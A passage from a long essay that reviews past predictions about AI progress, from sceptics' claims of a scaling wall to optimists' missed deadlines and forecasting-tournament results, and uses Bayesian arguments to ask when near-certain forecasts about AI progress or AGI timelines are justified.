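The next round of announcements, in November 2024, had better sources. Reuters reported Sutskever's remark about pretraining, along with delays and disappointing results at the leading companies. The Information reported on Orion, a model OpenAI was preparing. Altman had told staff in May to expect something significantly better than the previous flagship. Employees who had used Orion said it improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might be no better at coding.

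Within days, Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* rightly distinguished a plateau in pretraining from a halt in AI progress overall, and pointed to o1 as a possible way forward. There was already some evidence that giving a model more time to think could help. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had found that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

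The newsletter's author would not bet against further improvement, but expected it to be slower than in the previous dozen years. He also listed what would happen if progress really hit a wall, starting with a collapse in AI investment. Instead, investment kept growing, and progress sped up on most of the measures that Epoch AI checked.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so the disappointing leaks about Orion and the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 are evidence about one model, not two. Carlini found it only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark, and noted that OpenAI had described it in its technical report as "not a frontier model". He thought that from then on, ten times the spending might buy only a slightly better model. But he also thought it possible that models would outperform human experts at most intellectual work within three to five years, and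 he advised "wide margins of error", which has proved to be good advice.

GPT-5 was released that August after heavy promotion. Marcus (2026) recalls in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Altman had been saying it could do anything a PhD could. It disappointed many people by that standard, but METR measured its time horizon at about 1.5 times that of o3, which had been released less than four months earlier. That growth is equivalent to a doubling in six and a half months, close to the long-run pace.

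Well-informed observers became less optimistic too. ryan_greenblatt concluded that AI was unlikely to fully automate its own research before 2028 without a trend-breaking breakthrough. But in 2026 a later post on the same Redwood Research blog, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had performed well above expectations. Opus 4.6 then beat expectations that had already risen. Cotra's forecast for 2026 also looked too low within a few weeks of Opus 4.6's release. METR's test had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

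### An exam with a top mark

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (December 2025), Shukla plotted models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, against the computing power used to train them, and treated a score of 90% as a proxy for AGI. His curve reaches 90% at about 10^25 operations, where a tenfold increase in computing power adds about 12 percentage points. The same increase adds 3 points at 10^26 and less than 1 beyond 10^27. He concluded that scale alone was no longer the path to AGI.

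The curve would flatten even if models were improving quickly, because a model that already scores 90% can gain at most ten points. Shukla also fixed his curve to only two models, and the top of an S-shaped curve is hard to locate from two points. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to time horizons using 15 models and still put the ceiling far too low. The best models of 2025 already scored close to 90%, so Shukla's proxy also implied that AGI was almost here, which he plainly did not believe.

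He expected the next generation of models to be "marginally better at drastically higher cost". This testable prediction has done badly. METR's time horizons rose more than fivefold in the following year, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. His claim about scale alone may still be correct, because the newer models also benefited from better methods. He also didn't predict that progress would stop, and wrote that constraints "redirect" it.

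### Forecasts that came too early

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made the optimists' most quoted mistake. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would be better than radiologists within five years. He was expressing near certainty about something that would happen by 2021. Marcus pointed out in 2022 that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. Systems sometimes misread dirt on an image, and most looked only at the image, without the patient's history. Hinton's advice also overlooked the work radiologists do besides reading scans.

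Forecasts about self-driving cars failed in a similar way. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. There were none, and Tesla began a small service in Texas only in 2025. Yet Waymo, Google's sister company, opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities. Anyone who concluded from Musk's missed deadline that cars would never drive themselves was also wrong.

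Musk has made similar predictions about AI in general. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person "probably around the end of next year". In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars on each prediction and got no reply.

*2025 in AI predictions* judges Musk's forecast for 2025 "mostly false" but says AI's uneven abilities make it hard to grade. Other optimistic forecasts were easier to grade. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of 2025 his company would have AGI, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. His prediction was false. Aidan McLaughlin gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None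 did, which gives his forecast a Brier score of 0.36. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came less than a year after his deadline, with a different company's model.

The essay *Situational Awareness* predicted in 2024 that AI would be doing the work of an AI researcher by 2027. A two-year scorecard for the essay treats that prediction as still undecided. It also finds AI revenue well below the essay's rough projection of about $100 billion a year, with the highest estimate in March 2026 at about $60 billion.

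### Ninety per cent of the code

Dario Amodei's forecast about code is harder to judge because people disagree about what it meant. On 10 March 2025, he said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The first deadline therefore fell between June and September 2025. He did not say whose code he meant, and Fortune (2025) took him to mean 90% of all the code produced.

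On that reading, he was wrong. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI was writing about 20% to 40% of the code in most businesses outside Anthropic. It said the forecast was largely true at Anthropic, where Claude had written almost all of a new product.

When Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, it disclosed that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the filing. That was a year after the latest date in Amodei's forecast, and Anthropic has unusually good access to the technology and strong reasons to use it. The figure doesn't show when Anthropic first passed 90%, so the forecast may have come true there much sooner, but it failed by a wide margin for programming in general.

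Amodei was more careful about his larger claim. He told the same audience that within two to four years, models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any job that a person can do remotely. He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent", and said the technology might stop advancing immediately or within a few months. The earliest of his dates is still a few months away. In 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a ten-year forecast, but it would make a six-month forecast almost impossible to prove wrong.

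### How experts and superforecasters scored

The examples so far are ones that people remember. Forecasting tournaments give a better sample because the organisers fix the questions before anyone knows the answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and climate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

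Both groups underestimated AI. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
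| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four came from the same general improvement in language models. If they count as only one independent result, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1.

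The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 (experts) or $4.50 (superforecasters) a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. The experts were more accurate on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Neither individual forecasters nor the median of the whole group beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

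A later survey had very different respondents: 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter about AI. At the start of 2025, they forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
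|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
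| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

(OpenAI's o3, announced around the time the survey opened, had already raised the SWE-bench score to 71.7% and FrontierMath to 24%.)

These forecasters were more optimistic than almost anyone else, and they were about right on benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the starting figure they saw was out of date, and they overestimated public concern. Someone who expected AI to stop improving in January 2025 would have been far off on all five benchmarks. Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so accuracy over one year is weak evidence of who will be right over ten.

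Experts still tend to underestimate progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, the Mythos preview had already achieved more than four-fifths of the rise that experts expected.

### How far this record should move anyone

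Of the five announcements described here, from Marcus's essay to Shukla's curve, two concerned the same model, and neither Marcus in 2022 nor Shukla clearly predicted a halt. That leaves only two independent failed predictions, so Laplace's rule gives the next announcement a 1 in 4 chance of being right. Counting all five as failures would lower that chance to 1 in 7.

A more serious problem with counting failed predictions is that every announcement that a trend has ended will be wrong if it comes too early, even if the trend ends next year. The failures therefore mostly reflect the fact that AI has kept improving. A forecaster who started from the trend's age has already used that fact, and would count it twice by lowering the chance of a halt again because sceptics were wrong in 2022 and 2024.

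The record is more useful for judging the kinds of evidence sceptics relied on. The earlier example assumed a 30% chance of a disappointing release even if progress was continuing, which gave a likelihood ratio of 3. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 both disappointed people, and progress continued after both. If that persuades someone to raise the 30% to 45%, the ratio falls to 2. One such release would then raise a 20% credence that progress has stopped to 33% instead of 43%, and reaching 99% would take nine independent disappointments instead of six. A flattening score on a nearly solved exam should likewise count for less.

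Optimists' failed predictions should be judged the same way. Musk's missed dates are a reason to give his next date very little weight, but they are poor evidence about AI, since he would probably have named early dates whether progress was fast or slow. Hinton's and Amodei's errors are more informative, because both men knew the technology well and still misjudged how quickly other people would use it. Their errors are a reason for more caution in inferring workplace changes from benchmark scores, but have little bearing on whether those scores will keep rising.

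Selective memory distorts the record of earlier predictions. People repeat Hinton's remark because it was so confident and so wrong, but they rarely repeat dull forecasts that came true. Forecasters also remember their own successes. Amodei recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations that his circle had predicted in 2019 that models would earn billions of dollars and help with coding within five years, but a recollection is weaker evidence than a prediction published at the time. Marcus keeps a careful list of Musk's errors but grades his own essay more generously.

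The record is stronger evidence against extreme claims than against moderate ones. If someone gave a 20% chance of a stall in each of the past five years and none occurred, that is little evidence of poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see that result 33% of the time. Being 99% sure of a stall that didn't happen, even once, is much stronger evidence. Such a failure would be 50 times as likely if the forecaster's "99%" predictions came true only half the time as it would be if they came true 99% of the time.

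## When near certainty is justified

By Gott's formula, a seven-year trend has a 12.5% chance of ending within the next year, or odds of 1 to 7. Being 99% sure that it will end in that time means odds of 99 to 1, so a forecaster needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 99 × 7, or 693. The table gives the ratio for other levels of confidence, and for someone who expects the trend to continue.

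| Credence | Ratio needed to expect an end within a year | Ratio needed to expect another year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63 | 1.3 |
| 99% | 693 | 14 |
| 99.9% | 6,993 | 143 |
| 99.99% | 69,993 | 1,428 |

A likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. Moving from the default to 99.99% therefore requires evidence that had at most a 1 in 70,000 chance of occurring if the trend was going to last another year. Disappointing releases are much more common than that. If each one had a likelihood ratio of 3, it would take 6 independent disappointing releases to reach 99% and 11 to reach 99.99%. With a ratio of 2, which fits the record since GPT-4.5 better, it would take 10 and 17.

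A full stop needs stronger evidence still, because the 12.5% also covers a speed-up.

### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley writes in *The Philosophy of Statistics* (2000) that a person should give a claim a probability of 1 only if it follows logically from what they already know or assume. By the same reasoning, only a logical impossibility should get 0. Lindley named this rule after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland in 1650, begging its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

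This is because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, and zero times any ratio is still zero, so no evidence can ever change the person's mind. Lindley's own example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. He advised giving it a small probability, perhaps one in a million, because otherwise even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would make no difference. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the same point using log odds, a scale on which probabilities of 0 and 1 are infinitely far away, so no finite amount of ordinary evidence can reach them.

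Cromwell's rule allows a credence of 99.99%. Lindley was 99.9999% sure that the moon is not made of green cheese. But people in arguments about AI sometimes say 99.99% when they mean that nothing could persuade them. Someone who is truly 99.99% sure that progress has stopped should drop to 33% after seeing evidence that is 20,000 times more probable if progress is continuing than if it has stopped. Someone who cannot describe any result that would do this really has a credence of 100%, which the rule forbids.

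### When the argument itself may be wrong

Most extreme probabilities come from an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) studies this problem for calculations of catastrophic risk. Its formula is the same weighted average that combines a causal model with a base rate, and the weight is the chance that the argument is sound. An expert's calculation gives only the probability if the argument is sound. For example, a report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

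Suppose someone argues that the chance of further AI progress is 1 in 10,000. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10% chance of further progress if it is, then the overall chance of further progress is about 1 in 200.

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0051

The total is about 1 in 200. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a more extreme argument would barely change the result.

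The 10% figure favours the sceptic. If an argument that progress will end turns out to be wrong, the forecaster returns to the default estimate, which gives the trend an 87.5% chance of lasting another year. With a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, the chance of further progress is 4.4%, or about 1 in 23. Even if the argument would rule out progress completely when sound, the chance of a flaw has to be below 1.1% to justify 99% confidence that progress will end, and below about 1 in 8,750 to justify 99.99%.

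Careful work contains flaws more often than that. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Many of these errors are harmless, but another study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

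Physicists' work on the safety of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, had a subtler flaw. One influential analysis put the chance that it would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake, far larger than the risk being calculated. Part of the safety case relied on the fact that the Earth had survived natural collisions for so long. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The estimated risk was still tiny after they corrected the argument.

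Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is closer to the case of AI. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but he left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered. A sceptic who calculates that the next round of scaling will cost too much could make the same kind of mistake, by doing the arithmetic correctly but leaving out a method that nobody has discovered yet.

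Several independent arguments justify much more confidence than one. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.25%. With the same 10% as before, the chance of further progress falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 2,900, and a third argument lowers it to about 1 in 8,900. Sceptics argue from the shortage of text, the inefficiency of RL training and the limits of investors' money. But these arguments are far from independent, because one discovery that let models learn much more from the same data and chips would weaken all three.

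(Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument may be wrong. Even if they thought that 90% likely, they would still raise the report's one in a billion to about one in ten million.)

### How often sure things fail

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts in politics, economics and related fields. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, his later book on the subject, about 15% of the events that the experts gave little or no chance happened anyway, and about 27% of the events they considered sure things didn't happen. The experts were predicting politics rather than technology, and "sure thing" may not have meant 99% to all of them. Tetlock and his colleagues also complain in *Long range subjective probability* that reviewers keen to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. Still, 27% is far above the 1% failure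 rate that 99% confidence implies.

People can be overconfident because they overlook ways for a prediction to fail. *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016), from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public questions, found signs of this in users' most confident forecasts. It suggested that detailed questions make the problem worse. Each added condition is another way for the prediction to fail, but the detail can make the outcome easier to picture and so seem more likely.

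Hardly anyone has a long enough record to show that their 99.99% forecasts are that accurate. If a forecaster makes n independent predictions and all of them come true, we can rule out a failure rate above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a failure rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 predictions without a miss, and showing one below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Tetlock's experts made an average of 290 predictions each, at many different levels of confidence.

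A good record in one field may not carry over to another. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examined 353 million trades on prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. It found that how well prices matched results depended on the subject, the time left and the amount of trading. Within sports alone, *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but drifted from the true frequencies near its end. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 had earned their reputation mostly on other subjects.

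### Where tiny probabilities are right

Still, people hold many extreme credences, and most of them are correct. If Bob has one ticket in a fair lottery with ten million tickets, his chance of winning is one in ten million. The possibility that this argument is flawed does not change his chance. The lottery may be rigged, but *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* points out that there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else. If it is rigged for some unknown person, Bob's chance is still one in ten million. Both terms of Ord and colleagues' formula are tiny, so their sum is too.

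Strong evidence can also be easy to get. In *Strong Evidence is Common*, Mark Xu describes telling a stranger his name. Before he spoke, the odds that his name was Mark Xu were perhaps 1 to a million. Afterwards, the stranger would probably have bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence would show that name, which implies a likelihood ratio of 20 million. Looking up a capital city or opening one's eyes on a bus can provide equally strong evidence. Xu warns that people who work through Bayes' rule step by step may settle on middling probabilities because huge ratios feel unreasonable.

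*Strong Evidence is Common* is right that a person's claim to be named Mark Xu is strong evidence, because few people with another name would make it. A parody reply, *Weak Evidence is Common*, shows the limits of this lesson. Someone asks the writer whether he is evil, and he says no. An evil person would probably say the same, so the answer has a likelihood ratio of less than 2.

Marcello Herreshoff, commenting on Xu's essay, explained why it is harder to go from likely to nearly certain than from absurd to likely. If one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence, seeing a licence can make a stranger 99.9% sure of someone's name. Checking licences further can't make the stranger any surer, because a thief's licence would look exactly the same as a real one.

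For the first year, a permanent end to AI progress would look much like a two-year lull. If the two were equally probable beforehand and would produce the same flat results, a year of flat results could not raise the probability of a permanent end above 50%, however many tests agreed. The results would be strong evidence that something had changed, but they would not help determine which of the two had happened.

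Physical limits can also justify near certainty. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold every year for 30 years, the last would take about 5 × 10^47 operations. On chips as efficient as Nvidia's H100, that would use more than 25 years of the Sun's entire energy output, and chips a thousand times as efficient would still need about ten days of that output. Anyone can be nearly certain that growth at this rate will end within 30 years.

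### Which of these features scaling has

That certainty about the next 30 years does not justify certainty about the next one or two. A sceptic who is nearly sure that progress from scaling will end by 2028 needs to identify a limit that will stop it by then, but the known limits mostly make growth slower and more expensive.

The lottery argument works against the sceptic. It justifies near certainty that a particular person will lose, but not that everyone will. Similarly, a very specific claim, such as that AI progress will stop in March 2027, deserves a small probability because progress could stop in so many other months. The claim that scaling will bring some further progress is much broader, since it comes true if any leading developer gets a worthwhile gain from more pretraining, more RL training or more inference. The lottery argument therefore doesn't justify being 99.99% sure that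 this claim is false.

Claims about what AI can do now most resemble Xu's name. If someone is sure that models cannot solve a certain type of problem, a single solution that the developer could not have planted is enough to refute them. Sceptics have no equally quick way to prove that models will never solve it, because both sides would expect today's models to fail even if the problem were merely too hard for them.

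The length of the forecast also matters. Someone can examine this year's models and be nearly certain that they are better than last year's. Being as certain about next year's requires knowing of a cause that almost guarantees the result, and people only partly understand what causes AI progress.

### Multiplying ten steps

Another way to reach near certainty is to list everything that would have to happen and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for a competition run by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and required it to be in large-scale use. Sanders worked at OpenAI, and both said they expected AGI eventually.

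The table shows their estimates of the probability that each step succeeds by 2043, given that the earlier ones have. The last column tests how much the answer depends on every step being necessary. It assumes that when a step fails, developers find a way around it half the time.

| Step | Estimate | With a way round half the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 80% |
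| AI that learns faster than people | 40% | 70% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 58% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 80% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 73% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 85% |
| No delay caused by AI | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 85% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by a depression | 95% | 97.5% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 12% |

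Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities, none of them extreme, and arrive at 99.6% confidence that transformative AGI will not exist by 2043. They admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". But long chains of events really are improbable, and people tend to forget this. Moshrefi found that on the prediction market Kalshi, parlays (single bets that several things will all happen) cost more than the product of the prices of their parts, and that the excess grew with the number of parts. The excess seems to come from a markup added when parlays are priced, but buyers pay it anyway.

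Critics objected that the steps depend on one another. If AI gets good enough to speed up research, for example, then better algorithms, cheaper chips and capable robots all become more likely at once. A simplified case shows how much this can matter. Say there are five steps, and an even chance that AI greatly speeds up research. If it does, each step has a 90% chance of success. If it does not, each has a 10% chance. Taken one at a time, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 3%. The true chance that all five succeed is

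0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5 = 0.295

or about 30%, nearly ten times as high. Multiplication still gives the right answer if each probability takes the earlier successes into account. Success at the first step makes it much more likely that AI has sped up research, so the second step's probability rises to 82% and the third's to 89%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this and say their estimates are conditional in this way. For instance, they assume that a world on course for transformative AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world. They also think that success at earlier steps would make some later ones harder, because governments would rush to regulate AI and rivals might go to war over it. This is a fair reply to the charge that they simply multiplied unrelated numbers. It is harder to judge whether they adjusted the numbers enough, since few people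 can reliably imagine a world in which four difficult things have already happened and then estimate the probability of a fifth.

Critics also said that success in one area can make up for failure in another. Very efficient algorithms, for example, would reduce the need for cheap chips and new factories. The estimate of running costs allows for some of this by giving an 80% chance that AGI needs between a ten-thousandth and ten thousand times the computing power of the human brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also say that they kept the steps general to avoid excluding other routes. But the answer rises 30-fold if half the failures can be worked around, as the last column of the table shows. An estimate that sensitive cannot support a claim of less than 1% without very good reasons to think each step is essential.

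The possibility that the argument is flawed also raises the estimate. The competition's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. If there is a 10% chance that the ten-step method is badly wrong, and a 25% chance of AGI in that case, the overall chance of AGI is about 2.9%. For the overall chance to stay below 1%, the chance of a serious flaw must be less than about 2.4%.

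Even if their figure is right, it does not support the claim that progress will stop. They wrote that they expected "stunning advancements in AI over the next 20 years". For progress to stop completely, pretraining, every other kind of scaling and every new method would all have to fail, and each of those failures is improbable. Because probabilities shrink quickly when multiplied, this is a reason to be less confident of a stop.

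### What a wrong 99.99% costs

The Brier score, one of several rules for scoring forecasts, penalizes extreme mistakes lightly. A wrong forecast made with 95% confidence gets a penalty of 0.90, and one made with 99.99% confidence gets 0.9998.

The logarithmic score separates them much more clearly. It is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower scores are better. The same formula measures a language model's prediction error on a single token.

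| Credence in the claim | Score if the claim is true | Score if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.051 | 3.00 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite |

A forecaster who says 99.99% instead of 95% improves their score by 0.051 when they are right and worsens it by 6.2 when they are wrong. They need to be right about 121 times for every mistake to break even, so 99.99% scores better on average only when the true probability is above about 99.2%.

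A bet illustrates the difference between being 95% and 99.99% confident that progress will stop. Two people with these credences each have $10,000, which they must divide between "progress will stop" and "progress will continue" in proportion to their credences. They double whatever they put on the correct answer and lose the rest. If progress stops, the person at 95% ends up with $19,000 and the person at 99.99% with $19,998. If it continues, the first ends up with $1,000 and the second with $2.

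*AlphaBet* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train language models to forecast events, and instructs them never to give a probability of 0 or 1 to anything that is not truly impossible or certain. The instructions call a confident error "the costliest mistake under the scoring rule". They also forbid using "uncertain" to avoid giving an estimate, and ask the model to distinguish 60% from 70%.

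Refusing to go near 0% or 100% can also make forecasts less accurate. If an event has a true probability of 99.99%, a forecaster who always stops at 95% gets a worse score on average. In *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe how the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting team, won a tournament partly by pushing its probabilities towards 0 and 1 in the right cases. This can make sense when forecasters have separate information. If two people start at even odds and each finds independent evidence that justifies 80%, their combined evidence justifies odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

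In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The superforecasters' logarithmic score will be 0.08 better than the experts' if he does not, and 2.2 worse if he does. So 1% was a better forecast than 9% only if the true chance was below about 3.7%.

### Near certainty that progress will continue

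Optimists start with an advantage over a short period, because a seven-year trend has a default 87.5% chance of lasting another year. They need a likelihood ratio of only 14 to be 99% sure that it will, and good evidence about data centres under construction or recent results might provide that. The possibility of a flawed argument also reduces their confidence less. If an argument that would otherwise guarantee another year has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the trend then has its default 12.5% chance of ending, optimists can still be 99.4% sure that it will continue.

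No argument guarantees further progress, because data centres guarantee more computing power but not better models. If an argument for further progress leaves a 1% chance that progress will end even when the argument is sound, the total chance is about 1.6% once the possibility of a flaw is included, which puts the optimist's confidence below 99%. Being 99.99% confident would require a guarantee with less than a 1 in 1,250 chance of being flawed.

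Optimists' advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. Over seven years, the default chance that the trend ends is 50%, so an optimist whose argument has a 5% chance of being flawed can be at most 97.5% confident that the trend will continue. If progress has a 95% chance of continuing each year, given that it has lasted until then, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years. To be 99% sure of the whole decade, an optimist would need to average 99.9% for each year.

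Some threats to AI progress have little to do with whether scaling works. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 30% chance that war would derail transformative AGI by 2043, partly because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, or the sanctions that followed, could shut down most of the world's production of AI chips. They thought progress towards AGI would itself raise the risk of war. Spread evenly over 20 years, 30% is about 1.8% a year. If that is roughly right, this risk alone rules out 99% confidence that the supply of chips will grow without interruption for another year, though algorithms could keep improving during a shortage.

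The claim also has to be clear. Near certainty may be reasonable for a claim as broad as "Some model will set a new record on some hard test next year." "Time horizons will keep doubling every 3.6 months" is much narrower, and an ordinary slowdown could make it false. An employee who has tested an unreleased model and seen it beat every public one can be very sure that its release will set new records. This evidence is as direct as Xu's driving licence, but it covers only one model, and the employee has to forecast the next one like everybody else.

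## A dispute over odds of less than 1 in 10,000

In October 2025, the Canadian writer Yarrow Bouchard posted *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Many of its users expected AGI within two to seven years. Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%. In a second post that November, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), she wrote that her best guess for the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 might be below 1 in 10,000.

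Her claim is about whether AGI will arrive by a certain date. It could be true even if AI improved every year until 2032 and long afterwards, so evidence that progress is continuing does not refute it.

Her standard for AGI is also high. The system must match people in reliability, in adapting to new situations, in producing new ideas and in how little data it needs, so if a person can learn something from one example, AGI must be able to as well. The forecaster Nuño Sempere replied that AI could automate all human labour without learning that efficiently. He may be right, but a strict definition makes a low probability more reasonable.

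### Bouchard's premises

Bouchard started from how slowly AI learns. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained on 971,000 games between people and then played itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. She compared this with an imagined professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years of play. Even then, and without counting the 971,000 games, people learn StarCraft more than 2,500 times as fast. Some top players also suspect that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because it had stopped learning, while opponents who met it repeatedly learned its weaknesses.

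Many people who expect AGI soon think that more data and computing power will make up for slow learning. Bouchard gave five reasons why they won't:

- RL training cannot grow much further. She relied on Ord's estimate that another GPT-sized jump would take a million times as much computing power.
- AI models cannot learn from video in the way that language models learn from text. A word has a meaning but a single pixel does not, and there are far too many possible next frames to predict them pixel by pixel.
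- Most skills have no large body of data to train on. Hardly any recordings of psychotherapy sessions exist, for example, and important negotiations happen behind closed doors.
- Most jobs keep changing, so a worker has to adapt after seeing only a few examples.
- Models generalise badly, which means they do poorly in situations that their training data did not cover. She asked why language models, with almost all written knowledge available to them, had not produced one correct new idea in any field.

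These premises are about causes, so they are the right kind of reason to depart from a base rate. But they are mainly about language models and scaling, so to reach 1 in 10,000, Bouchard also had to rule out AGI being built by some other method.

### How long a new method takes

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Bouchard that language models will not become AGI, but he objected to her claim that a better method, even if discovered soon, was extremely unlikely to lead to AGI within seven years. He asked her to imagine hearing in 2018 that within seven years a method described in a paper or two would attract hundreds of billions of dollars, pass PhD qualifying exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He said that she would have called this extremely unlikely too, and that it had happened.

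Bouchard had a good reply. If language models are a path to AGI, seven years were not enough to reach it, and people who expect AGI in another two to seven years are assuming it takes nine to 14 years in total. Otherwise, the history of language models shows only that AI can change a great deal in seven years, which she already accepted.

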